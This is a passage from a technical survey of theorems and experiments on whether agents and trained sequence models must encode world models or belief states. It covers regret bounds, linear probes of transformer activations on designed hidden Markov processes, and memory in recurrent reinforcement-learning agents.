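Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, answers this question by looking for predictions instead of hidden states. Nayebi uses the tests that define a predictive state and writes each as $T=(\alpha,W)$, where $\alpha$ is a sequence of actions and the event $W$ is any set of observation sequences that might follow. For a robot in a hall, $\alpha$ might be "turn left and take two steps" and $W$ might be "a red box comes into view". Let $p_T(h)$ be the probability that $W$ occurs if the agent takes the actions $\alpha$ after history $h$.

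Each test becomes a bet on whether $W$ will happen. After history $h$, the agent reports $L$ for yes or $R$ for no. The actions $\alpha$ are then carried out regardless of the report, and the agent wins if its report was right.

Let $m=|p_T(h)-\tfrac12|$ be the margin, the distance of the test's probability from a coin flip. The better report wins with probability $\tfrac12+m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12-m$. If the agent makes the worse report with probability $w$, its chance of winning falls short of the best chance by $2mw$. Nayebi defines regret as this shortfall divided by the best chance:

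$$\delta=\frac{2mw}{\tfrac12+m}=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

In the left-right example, the reading after a first "left" is "left" again with probability 0.644, so the margin is 0.144 and the fraction is about 0.45. An agent that bets on "right" a quarter of the time has a regret of 0.11. On a fair coin toss, the margin is zero, so the agent has zero regret however it bets.

For tests with a margin of at least $\gamma$, the fraction is at least

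$$c(\gamma)=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

and therefore $w\le\delta/c(\gamma)$. An agent with little regret must usually make the better report whenever the answer is reasonably clear. Nayebi requires the regret to be low only on average over histories and tests, and the agent may randomise. Suppose the average regret is 0.02 and half the bets have a margin of at least 0.25. Since $c(0.25)$ is two thirds, the agent makes the worse report in at most 6% of those bets.

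The tests also have to be varied. If almost every tested event happens regardless of what came before, an agent can always report $L$ and have almost no regret while remembering nothing, much like the regulator with one fixed action. Nayebi therefore assumes that the evaluation includes both events that are clearly likely to happen and events that are clearly unlikely to.

### The no-aliasing bound

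Nayebi links an agent's reports to its memory by writing the memory as $M(h)$, a function of the history $h$, and letting the report depend on the history only through $M(h)$. The function is the same for every bet, so the agent can't store only the fact that a particular bet requires.

Take two histories $h$ and $h'$ that end in the same observation. The memory merges them if $M(h)=M(h')$. This does no harm if every test has the same probability after both. It does harm if there is a witness, a test $T$ with

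$$p_T(h)\ge\tfrac12+\gamma\quad\text{and}\quad p_T(h')\le\tfrac12-\gamma$$

The better report is $L$ after $h$ and $R$ after $h'$. But the agent has the same memory in both cases, so it reports $L$ with the same probability $q$. It makes the worse report with probability $1-q$ after $h$ and $q$ after $h'$, which average to one half for any $q$. So its regret, averaged over the two histories, is at least $c(\gamma)/2$.

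Now draw a pair of histories and a test at random, and let $A$ be the probability that the memory merges the pair and the test is a witness against it. Nayebi calls $A$ the witnessed aliasing mass. The average regret $\bar\delta$ then satisfies

$$\bar\delta\ge A\cdot\frac{c(\gamma)}{2}$$

Suppose a ball has rolled behind a screen that looks the same wherever the ball ended up. A look behind the left end would reveal the ball with probability 0.75 after one history and 0.25 after the other. An agent that remembers which history it had wins three quarters of its bets on whether the ball is there. An agent that has merged the two histories wins half on average, so its regret is $1-0.5/0.75$, or one third. The formula gives the same figure for $\gamma=0.25$. If 30% of draws are like this one, the average regret is at least $0.3\times\tfrac13=0.10$, even if the agent bets perfectly on the rest.

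The inequality is more useful in the other direction, for bounding aliasing from measured regret. If an experimenter measures a regret of 0.02 on such pairs, the witnessed aliasing mass at $\gamma=0.25$ can't exceed 0.06. The experimenter doesn't need access to the network, but does need to know the best achievable score, because regret is measured against it.

Nayebi also applies the bound to hidden conditions that persist, which could include whether the floor is slippery today. If the correct confident bet depends on the condition, an agent with little regret needs different memory states for different conditions. Nayebi compares such memory variables to functional primitives of emotion. The proof doesn't depend on this comparison and would also apply to a stored flag for whether the floor is slippery.

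### What fair bets miss

The bound applies only when two histories give a test probabilities on opposite sides of one half. If the probability is 0.95 after one history and 0.60 after the other, the better report is $L$ both times, so an agent that merges the histories has no regret on that test even though it can't distinguish the two probabilities.

Nayebi proves that sometimes no set of tests, however large, can expose the difference. The proof uses two worlds that each amount to a biased coin under a cover. The coin shows heads with probability 0.6 in one world and 0.9 in the other. Any action removes the cover, and the agent sees the same face from then on, so every future is either all heads or all tails. For any event, the better report is $L$ if the event includes the all-heads future and $R$ if it does not. This rule is the same in both worlds, so two agents can answer every possible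 bet perfectly and identically even though the correct predictive states differ. An agent that stored only the fact that heads is more likely would also answer perfectly.

The example works because these worlds contain no other source of chance. If the scene also included a spinner that independently came up red 60% of the time, the event "heads and red" would have probability 0.36 in the first world and 0.54 in the second, so the better report would differ between the two worlds.

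Nayebi supplies the extra source of chance artificially. In a threshold bet, the agent chooses between betting on $W$ and taking a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability $\lambda$. An optimal agent bets on $W$ whenever $p_T(h)$ is greater than $\lambda$, so offering the same test against many lotteries shows roughly where $p_T(h)$ lies. With $K$ lotteries whose winning probabilities are evenly spaced, at $(k-\tfrac12)/K$ for $k=1,\dots,K$, the estimate $\hat p_T(h)$ is the average probability with which the agent prefers the test. Its mean squared error satisfies

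$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p_T(h)-p_T(h))^2\big]\le 2\bar\delta_K+\frac{1}{4K^2}$$

where $\bar\delta_K$ is the average regret over these bets.

With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal agent prefers the first coin to six of the lotteries and the second coin to nine, so the estimates are 0.6 and 0.9. With a single lottery at one half, the bound is 0.25, which allows the estimate to be off by a half, so the agent's choice shows only whether the probability is above or below one half.

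The regret term soon dominates the error bound as lotteries are added. At an average regret of 0.01, ten lotteries guarantee a typical error of no more than 0.15, and adding more can lower that bound only to 0.14. An agent can therefore bet very well and still leave its predictions uncertain by that much.

To recover the rule for updating predictions as well, Nayebi further assumes that the world has a linear predictive state with $d$ tests. The experimenter then needs $d$ histories whose predictive states are linearly independent, and must offer threshold bets on each of the $d$ tests and on the same tests preceded by one more action and observation. Solving linear equations then gives the update rule, but can amplify small errors in the bets. Littman and colleagues' line of five positions has five such tests, two actions and two observations. For this world, Nayebi's guarantee requires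 an average regret below 0.001, even if the histories are well chosen, so that the inverse of the matrix formed by their predictive states has norm 1.

A world model that outputs probabilities is easier to query than an agent that places bets, because each probability gives an answer at every threshold. Training with the usual logarithmic loss also pushes the model to keep more distinctions than success at fair bets requires, provided that the data contain the relevant observations. For example, if the model merges two equally common histories after which an event has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60, its best prediction after both is 0.775, which raises the average loss by 0.14 bits per prediction.

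### Goals about true states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, recovers the hidden transition probabilities themselves, though Nayebi argues that low regret is not enough to recover them in general. Cifuentes uses the same goals as Richens and colleagues, which refer to the true state of the world even when the agent cannot see it.

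Suppose the robot that faces the door is now blindfolded. It presses the blue or red button and then wanders at random, while an umpire who can see everything counts how often the door opens in the first 20 pushes. Because the robot can reach every state and the goal has no deadline, it will eventually push the door 20 times. Each push succeeds with probability 0.3 whether or not the robot knows it is pushing the door. After the first step, no strategy does better than wandering at random, so only the choice of button matters. To press the right button for each $k$, the robot's policy must reflect the probability 0.3, and the experimenter can infer that probability from the robot's choices as before.

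The agent can randomise here too, but $\delta$ must be below one half, because an agent that chooses a button by tossing a coin succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, and we can learn nothing from its choices. For the door, with 100 pushes and $\delta=0.1$, Cifuentes's bound on the error is 0.074.

Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive because it holds even in a world where every state looks the same and the agent can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. The proof assumes an agent that already chooses well, so it does not need to explain how a robot that sees nothing could have learned the number. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for taking time might make the theorem false, since random wandering would no longer be optimal.

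In this proof, the robot has to know a fixed fact about how the world works, which a trained network could keep in its weights. It doesn't need to track where it is or whether the door is open, and the optimal strategy in the proof ignores every observation after the first step. The theorem is about knowledge of hidden dynamics, so it gives no reason to expect a latent to carry the current hidden state.

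If the goals were about observations instead, the blindfolded robot could act optimally without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes acknowledges this and leaves open which transitions one could then recover.

### Resets

Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (ICML 2026) uses a different extra assumption, that the world can be reset to its starting point. An experimenter can ask about repeated attempts from the same state in a fully observed world, but in a partially observed one the agent's situation is its entire history, which only gets longer, so the same situation may never recur. Resets let the experimenter regenerate a history and probe the agent again. Goyal and Yadav prove that, with resets, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of how its observations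 evolve.

Repeated looks also separate the two covered coins. An agent can bet on whether at least eight of ten looks will show heads, with a reset after each look. The probability is 0.17 for the coin with a 0.6 chance of heads and 0.93 for the other, so the better bet is "no" for the first coin and "yes" for the second, and no lottery is necessary.

Regenerating an exact history can take a very long time. If each step has a one-in-four chance of turning out as before, a ten-step history recurs about once in a million episodes. Goyal and Yadav therefore also accept histories that lead to approximately the same belief. This exponentially reduces the number of samples needed but adds a small, bounded error.

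| Result | What the goals refer to | Main assumptions | What the agent's choices determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | True states, visible to the agent | Near-optimal on every goal up to a given depth | Transition probabilities |
| Cifuentes | True states, possibly hidden from the agent | No deadlines, $\delta$ below one half | Transition probabilities |
| Nayebi, fair bets | Observations | Low average regret, clear cases of both kinds | Histories that the memory must keep apart |
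| Nayebi, threshold bets | Observations and lotteries | Low average regret | Probabilities of the tested events |
| Goyal and Yadav | A rich class of goals | Optimal agent, episodic resets | How observations evolve |

The papers' theorems are compatible, although they can seem to disagree about whether competent behaviour reveals the hidden world. Cifuentes recovers hidden transitions because the umpire's scoring depends on hidden states. Nayebi's bets depend only on what the agent will observe, so they cannot distinguish two hidden mechanisms that produce the same observations. Goyal and Yadav also recover the dynamics of observations, using resets where Nayebi uses lotteries. Nayebi's no-aliasing bound is the most relevant of these results to what a latent must carry from one moment to the next, because it applies directly to memory.

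### From behaviour to the network

All these proofs work from the agent's behaviour, so they apply even to a system whose weights are private, but they can't locate anything inside a network. Nayebi's $M(h)$ is whatever the agent's reports depend on. In a recurrent network, that is the latent carried from step to step. In a transformer that can reread its old frames, it includes all those frames, and the bound holds even if no single layer summarises them. A recording of everything the agent has seen would also satisfy the bound.

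The bound also does not guarantee that a probe will succeed. It requires only that $M(h)$ and $M(h')$ differ, and a difference in the sixth decimal place of one number would be enough. A probe can therefore fail on an agent with low regret.

Nayebi proves that two agents with vanishing regret must have the same memories up to a relabelling, but only under the further assumption that neither keeps any distinction the tests don't require. Because the labels can differ, a probe trained on one agent may fail on the other. Trained networks often keep more distinctions than they need, so the next question is how much of this surplus survives training in real agents.

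Richens and colleagues note that their method can also underestimate what an agent knows about the world if the agent plans badly. Such an agent's poor choices reveal little of what it knows, but a probe of its activations might still find that knowledge.

Theorems of this kind cannot show that an agent must remember a distinction its tasks never test, and they guarantee little about distinctions the tasks rarely test. Suppose an agent's average regret is 0.01, and 5% of its tests concern objects behind screens. At $\gamma=0.25$, Nayebi's bound still allows a witnessed aliasing mass of 0.6 within that 5%, so the agent could have an excellent overall score and forget most of what goes behind a screen.

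## Sequence models compared with an exactly computed belief

Theorems about agents that perform well don't show what an ordinary trained network stores. Researchers can test this most precisely when they design the hidden process themselves, because they then know its probabilities and can compute the exact belief at every step. They train the network on data generated by the process and fit a probe to predict that belief from the network's activations.

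Most of these experiments use a hidden Markov model, which is a POMDP without actions or rewards. A hidden state changes at random with fixed probabilities, and each step produces a visible symbol, called a token. The network is usually a transformer trained, like a language model, to predict the next token. Its training data does not include the hidden states or how many there are.

### The Mess3 process

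Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits a token. State 1 usually emits A, state 2 usually emits B and state 3 usually emits C. Each state emits its usual token with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075.

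Before any token arrives, each state has probability one third. If the first token is A, the probability of state 1 rises to 0.85 and the other two fall to 0.075 each. If the next token is B, the update first accounts for possible transitions between states, which changes the belief to (0.7725, 0.1138, 0.1138). Multiplying these probabilities by the chance of a B in each state gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085, and dividing each by their sum gives the new belief.

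| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Three of these histories end in A, but each gives state 1 a different probability, so the last token alone does not determine the belief. The token counts do not determine it either, because A then B gives a different belief from B then A.

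A belief that assigns probabilities to three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each new token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle that leans towards one corner. The next token does the same to the result, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal of triangles within triangles, which a network would be unlikely to reproduce by accident.

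Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a context of ten tokens on data from this process. They then fed it every possible input sequence and recorded its residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. This vector has 64 dimensions. Linear regression gave them a matrix $W$ and a vector $c$ such that

$$b\approx Wa+c$$

where $a$ is the activation after the final layer and $b$ is the exact belief. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error in the probabilities of no more than about 0.02.

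A flexible enough regression can produce almost any pattern, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also became clearer during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions improved.

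### Trained and untrained networks

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) compared trained networks with randomly initialised ones on Mess3 and two other processes. The same regression fitted the trained transformers and recurrent networks well, but fitted the random networks badly.

Abdullah X (2026) reached a different result in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, using two-layer transformers and processes with four hidden states. A linear probe explained 78% to 93% of the variance of the exact belief, but it did about as well on untrained networks. On the process of medium difficulty, the probe's average divergence from the exact belief was 0.0246 with the trained networks and 0.0247 with the untrained ones. A probe given only the last four tokens did better than both, at 0.0114.

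The amount of training probably explains much of the disagreement. Abdullah X stopped training once a network's loss came within 0.02 nats per token of the ideal (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Training used 1,200 sequences, batches of 256 and at most 30 passes through the data, which allows at most about 150 weight updates, compared with a million for the 2024 network. The stopping rule was also too lenient for the hardest process. Its states emit such similar tokens that even knowing the current state would improve predictions by only about 0.019 nats on average, so a network that ignored the history could have met the rule. The study is therefore weak evidence against learned beliefs in well-trained networks, though it confirms the need for an untrained baseline when a few recent tokens nearly determine the belief.

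### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) edited each activation in the original Mess3 network so that the probe would decode a chosen belief, then checked whether the network's next-token probabilities changed to match. They compared ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

| Probe | Error in reading the belief | Error in the predictions after editing |
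|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |

The ordinary probe recovered the belief almost perfectly, but edits based on it barely changed the output. The ridge probe was less accurate and visibly distorted the triangle, yet edits based on it mostly changed the output as the theory predicts.

The difference comes from how regression assigns weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

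$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the activations along that direction, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the ridge penalty. Ordinary regression sets $\lambda$ to zero. A direction along which the activations barely vary can then receive an enormous weight because of a tiny covariance with the belief. In the Mess3 network, one direction with almost no variance held over 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. A minute edit along it changes the probe's reading without affecting the network.

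Testing on held-out data did not reveal the problem, because the ordinary probe still read the belief about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe on new sequences. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by testing which value steered the network best, so the ridge probe's good steering is partly a result of selection. But they fitted every candidate probe only to read beliefs, and the chosen one came within 29 degrees of a plane found by directly optimising the effect of edits. The ordinary probe was nearly at right angles to that plane.

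These edits changed the activations after the last layer, where the network only converts them into next-token probabilities. They show that the network uses the information to predict the next token, but they can't show that it uses its current belief to compute its next belief.

### Distinctions the next token does not need

In Mess3, the next-token probabilities and the belief contain the same information. If $b_1$ is the current probability of state 1, the next token is A with probability $0.114+0.659\,b_1$, and the same formula holds for the other two state-token pairs. A network that predicts the next token accurately must therefore have the information in the belief. This requires memory, since the last token alone doesn't determine the belief. But finding the belief in the network is not evidence that the network keeps anything beyond what its next prediction requires.

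Shai and colleagues tested this with a second process, called RRXOR, which repeats a cycle of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows where the cycle begins and has just seen its first bit. That bit doesn't help predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the observer will need it to predict the third. If the second bit is 1, for example, the third will be 1 if the first was 0, and 0 if the first was 1.

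An observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle can reach 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the beliefs they recovered from the network. These distances agreed closely with those between the exact beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) and much less with those between the next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$), so the network kept distinctions between beliefs that do not affect its next prediction.

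A recurrent network has to keep distinctions between beliefs that matter only for later tokens. As Shai and colleagues acknowledge, the case is weaker for a transformer, which can attend to the earlier tokens again. Training can still lead it to store these distinctions, because later positions read the activations at earlier positions, and errors on later tokens therefore also adjust how the network computes those activations. The last layer's output is an exception because it is used only to predict the next token. This fits the finding that the RRXOR beliefs could not be read from the final layer.

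The probe recovered the RRXOR beliefs only when it received the activations of all the layers together. Shai and colleagues report their shuffling and held-out tests for Mess3, not for RRXOR. They also mention a transformer with hand-written weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so a linear probe would fail on it.

### How attention approximates the update

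A Bayes filter takes in one token at a time, and each update depends on the previous belief. An attention head instead adds up contributions from all the earlier positions at once, using weights that cannot be negative. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a sum can compute and compared it with one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3.

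Their constrained belief starts from the long-run probabilities of the states, $\pi$, and adds a separate correction for each token:

$$\hat b_t=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left[\Pr(S_t\mid o_s)-\pi\right]$$

Here $S_t$ is the current hidden state and $o_s$ is the token at position $s$. The term in brackets is how much this token would change the probabilities if it were the only one observed. Older tokens matter less because the state may have changed since. If the process moves to each of the other states with probability $x$, every step multiplies the change from a token by $1-3x$.

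In one version, $x$ is 0.15 and each state emits its own token with probability 0.6. A single A changes the belief to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a correction of +0.267 for state 1 and −0.133 for the others. One step later, the correction is 0.55 times as large. If the next token is B, adding its correction gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), close to the exact belief of (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The sum is less accurate when tokens repeat. After a long run of As, it gives state 1 a probability of 0.926, while the exact belief levels off at 0.818. The sum is too high because it includes the full correction for every A, while the Bayes update gives less weight to a token that earlier tokens had already made likely.

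The sum is not always a probability distribution. With the 2024 settings, where tokens are more informative, A followed by B gives state 3 a "probability" of −0.14.

This theory predicts that the activations just after attention will form a different fractal from the exact beliefs, and Piotrowski and colleagues found the predicted fractal. The attention weights shrank to about $1-3x$ of their value with each token further back, and they hardly depended on what the tokens were. The vectors that attention added pointed towards the three corners of a triangle. The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, warped this fractal into the shape of the exact beliefs. The activations after attention matched the prediction most closely when a state emitted its own token with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and the match worsened gradually outside that range.

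When $x$ is greater than one third, the factor $1-3x$ is negative. At $x=0.5$, the process never stays in the same state from one step to the next, so evidence for state 1 at one step is evidence against it at the next. A single attention head can't reverse the sign of a contribution from one position to the next. Networks with one head failed to form the right geometry, but networks with two heads formed it by having the heads add vectors in opposite directions.

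Piotrowski and colleagues noticed the decay in the attention weights before they built it into the theory, so the match between the two is not an independent test. The other relations they derived mostly held, except that the input vectors at the first two positions had the wrong sign. They did not explain how the network carries out the final warping.

These one-layer networks recompute the belief from the tokens at each position, without using the belief they computed at the previous one. A probe that finds an accurate belief in a transformer therefore shows what the latent contains, but the memory may be the stored text. Deeper transformers could in principle do the full calculation, because successive Bayes updates amount to a chain of matrix products that a network can combine in pairs. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes such a construction, whose depth grows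 only logarithmically with the length of the history.

### Which hidden process the belief refers to

A network receives only tokens, and infinitely many hidden processes can produce tokens with the same statistics. Suppose we replace state 1 of Mess3 with two states, 1a and 1b, that behave identically, with a coin toss deciding between them whenever the process would be in state 1. The token statistics don't change. The correct belief covers four states and always divides the old probability of state 1 equally between 1a and 1b. A linear probe would fit this belief just as well as the original one, so we can't conclude from a good fit that the data came from three states.

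All these processes imply the same predictions about future tokens. Riechers and colleagues show that the geometry of the smallest adequate set of beliefs is unique up to a linear transformation, which is the kind of transformation a linear probe learns. The probe therefore recovers a predictive state, expressed in the coordinates of whichever process the experimenter chose.

Riechers and colleagues made this clearer with a process called Bloch Walk. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate it, but its predictive state is a point in a disc, which physicists would use to describe a single quantum bit. Transformers and recurrent networks trained on its tokens reproduced the disc, and the angles between their recovered states matched the exact ones with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. Networks whose activations are ordinary numbers can do this without quantum computing, because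 two such numbers are enough to specify a point in a disc.

The same networks fitted an approximate hidden Markov model much less well ($R^2$ between 0.42 and 0.56), but that approximation uses only the last three tokens, so it was a weak alternative. More importantly, the networks had a compact predictive state even though there was no finite set of hidden states over which to define a belief.

It is reasonable to call this a belief about "the" hidden state when the experimenter has a good reason to care about a particular process. In a simulated room, for instance, the ball has a position whether or not other descriptions would predict the images equally well. But the experimenter chooses that description when training a probe on positions, so the probe's success does not show that the network divides the world into balls and positions.

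### A hidden variable planted in text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, created a less artificial test by having the language model Gemma-2-2B write ordinary-looking text under a hidden influence. At every token, Jerpelea added one of eight directions to the model's activations, which slightly changed the next-word probabilities. The directions, chosen to be unrelated to one another, came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features.

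The hidden state was the active direction, one of eight arranged in a ring. At each token, the state stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so each state lasted about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens and trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

One can still compute an exact belief here. For any text so far, running Gemma once with each of the eight directions gives the next token's probability under each direction. Jerpelea recomputed Gemma's internal record of the text at every step, so that earlier directions could influence the next token only through the visible words. A Bayes update then combines these probabilities with the known transitions to give the exact belief over the eight states.

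A ridge regression from the new transformer's activations to this belief reached an $R^2$ of 0.49 at the best layer. The probe gave the most weight to the true state 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for the ideal observer. The observer used Gemma's exact probabilities, which the new transformer had to learn from samples, so the probe may have been unable to reach 76.2%.

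Jerpelea trained one control model on text written without any added directions. Its activations predicted the belief poorly, but it still identified the current state more often than chance because the eight features also occur in normal text. Jerpelea trained a second control on text with the same eight directions and the same average duration, but with each change leading to any of the other seven states with equal probability. On the ring documents, this second control reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 and an accuracy of about 52%.

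So most of the fit comes from recognising what text looks like under each direction. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08, about a sixth of the total, to knowing which states can follow which. In support of this, the main model and the second control did equally well before the first change of state in each document, where knowledge of the ring should hardly help.

The network's representations of the states also reflect the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state and found the eight averages arranged in a circle, but noticed that this could result from traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. To rule this out, Jerpelea used only text from before the first change of state. The circle was no longer the most prominent pattern, but a circle in the correct order still accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages at one layer. It fitted better than any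 of the other 2,519 possible orders, while in both controls the true order did no better than a typical one. This is evidence that the network learned the ring, a fixed feature of the process, and it is separate from the evidence that the network tracks the current state. Jerpelea did not test either finding by intervention.

### Hidden cards in poker

Poker seems well suited as a test because players must estimate their opponents' cards from their bets. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a model based on GPT-2 on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em, written as text, and then probed its activations for two quantities.

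One probed quantity was the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe identified it about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98% of the time. The rank follows directly from the player's own cards and the cards on the table, so a model given those cards can compute it without a belief about anything hidden.

The other was equity, a player's chance of winning the hand, estimated by simulation. For this test, Kamel and colleagues masked every private card except player one's. A nonlinear probe's predictions correlated with the simulated values at 0.59, which corresponds to about 35% of the variance. Equity averages over the cards that player one cannot see. A pair of aces has a high chance of winning against unknown opponents, and one can work that out without learning anything from the betting.

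A more direct test would probe the model for the probability of each pair of cards a particular opponent might hold. When player one has seen only two cards, there are 1,225 possible pairs for each opponent, and every bet makes some of them more likely than others. Kamel and colleagues did not compute or probe this distribution. They prove that predictions are linear functions of the belief and suggest that linear probes should therefore work, but this follows only if the network stores the belief linearly, which the proof does not establish. They also point to triangular patterns in the activations that resemble those of Mess3, although any three groups of points that are not in a line form a triangle. The study shows that the model represents the strength of a visible hand, but it does not test whether the model infers hidden cards.

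### From small processes to large models

The 2024 processes had three and five hidden states and two or three tokens. A language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and a realistic list of hidden states would be astronomically long. A belief over $n$ states takes $n-1$ numbers. As Shai and colleagues point out, the full belief for a realistic board game would not fit in the residual stream, so a large model would have to compress it.

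One way to compress a belief is to treat the world as separate parts. Five hidden variables with three states each have 243 joint states, so a full belief takes 242 numbers. If the variables stay independent once the tokens are known, five separate beliefs hold the same information in ten numbers, two per variable. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the outputs of five three-state processes, merged into a single stream with a vocabulary of 432 tokens. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, close to the ten that separate beliefs require. The activations represented each process in its own plane, nearly at right angles to the others.

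They also replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the variables dependent, so keeping a separate belief about each one is no longer exact. The networks' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions early in training. When there was a lot of noise, they later expanded to recover the lost information. This suggests that large models might also hold many small beliefs and neglect some of the links between them. However, each small belief in this experiment corresponds one-to-one with the prediction for its own part of the next token, so the result does not show that large models keep distinctions they will need only later.

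*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for similar structures in Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on natural text. Levinson grouped the model's features and found 13 groups whose activity fitted a triangle or tetrahedron. A true mixture of possibilities should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group, and five groups passed this test on at least some of the data. None of the three randomly assembled groups passed. Steering the model towards different corners was less conclusive, because the random groups scored up to 0.358 and only one of the five successful groups scored higher, at 0.419.

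The corners of that group seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person writing, though a separate language model could not reliably recognise the second-person corner. Natural text has no known hidden process, so Levinson had no exact belief to compare with these shapes. Grammatical person is usually clear from the words, so even a confirmed triangle would be little evidence of whether the model remembers or infers something that the text leaves out.

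## Recurrent agents: which hidden variables training keeps

A belief about the process that generates tokens helps a network predict them, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning may have only a reward to learn from. If its memory holds information about hidden variables, either that information helped it earn reward or training never removed it. Experiments on such agents can therefore show which parts of the belief remain when the agent is not explicitly trained to model the world.

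### Memory and belief in a T-maze

Lambrechts and colleagues trained small recurrent networks by deep recurrent Q-learning. At each step the network reads the latest action and observation, updates its memory and outputs a number for each possible action. That number estimates $Q$, the largest discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes the action now. Training moves the estimate towards

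$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(h',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $h'$ is the history one step later and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Nothing in this target refers to the hidden state. Lambrechts and colleagues tried five types of recurrent unit, including the widely used LSTM and GRU, and trained each one four times in every environment.

Their simplest environment is a T-shaped maze. A sign at the start shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor. The agent then walks 50 cells to a junction, past corridor cells that all look the same, and has to turn toward the treasure. It gains 4 points for reaching the treasure and loses 0.1 for bumping into a wall.

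With two layouts and 51 positions in each, the agent can be in 102 states before the final turn. Its moves always succeed, so the exact belief puts all its probability on the true state. An optimal agent visits the 102 states equally often, so a memory holding the whole belief would carry $\log_2 102=6.67$ bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. The current observation distinguishes only the start, the corridor and the junction, which provides about 0.3 bits. At least 6.2 bits must therefore have come from memory.

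To act perfectly, the agent needs only one of these bits, the direction on the sign. It can walk right until it sees the junction, without counting cells. Nearly all the other information is about its position, which it needs to predict $Q$. With $\gamma=0.98$, the treasure's discounted value rises from 1.46 points at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction. Lambrechts and colleagues note that $Q$ generally requires a richer summary of the history than the best policy does. They expect similar results from other reinforcement learning methods, but a network that outputs only actions would have less need to track its position.

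### How the estimator works

Lambrechts and colleagues could not calculate the 6.5 bits exactly, so they used the mutual information neural estimator, or MINE. It trains a separate network $T$ to score pairs, each consisting of a memory vector $m$ and a belief $b$. In matched pairs, both come from the same moment. In shuffled pairs, they come from different moments. Any scoring rule gives a lower bound on the information:

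$$I(m;b)\ge\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T(m,b)]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(m,b)}\big]$$

The estimator adjusts $T$ to maximize the right side. Suppose that the memory stores only the direction on the sign and the belief concerns nothing else. If $T$ gives a score of $c$ to pairs that agree and a very large negative score to pairs that disagree, the first term is $c$. Half the shuffled pairs agree by chance, so the second term is $\log(e^c/2)$, and the difference is $\log 2$, or one bit.

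MINE can detect dependence that a linear probe would miss, but each estimate is a lower bound, so a low one may only mean that $T$ is poor at scoring. In a 100-cell version of the maze, the estimate for the best agents reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits, which doesn't show whether the memory lacked the other 0.66 bits or the estimator missed them.

The estimate also weights all bits equally. A memory that held the exact position but nothing about the sign would score 5.67 bits out of 6.67, or 85%, and the agent would still take the wrong turn half the time. A complete recording of the history would get the maximum score, so a high estimate can't rule out the readout fallacy that Kalburge and Lengyel describe.

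### Information and reward

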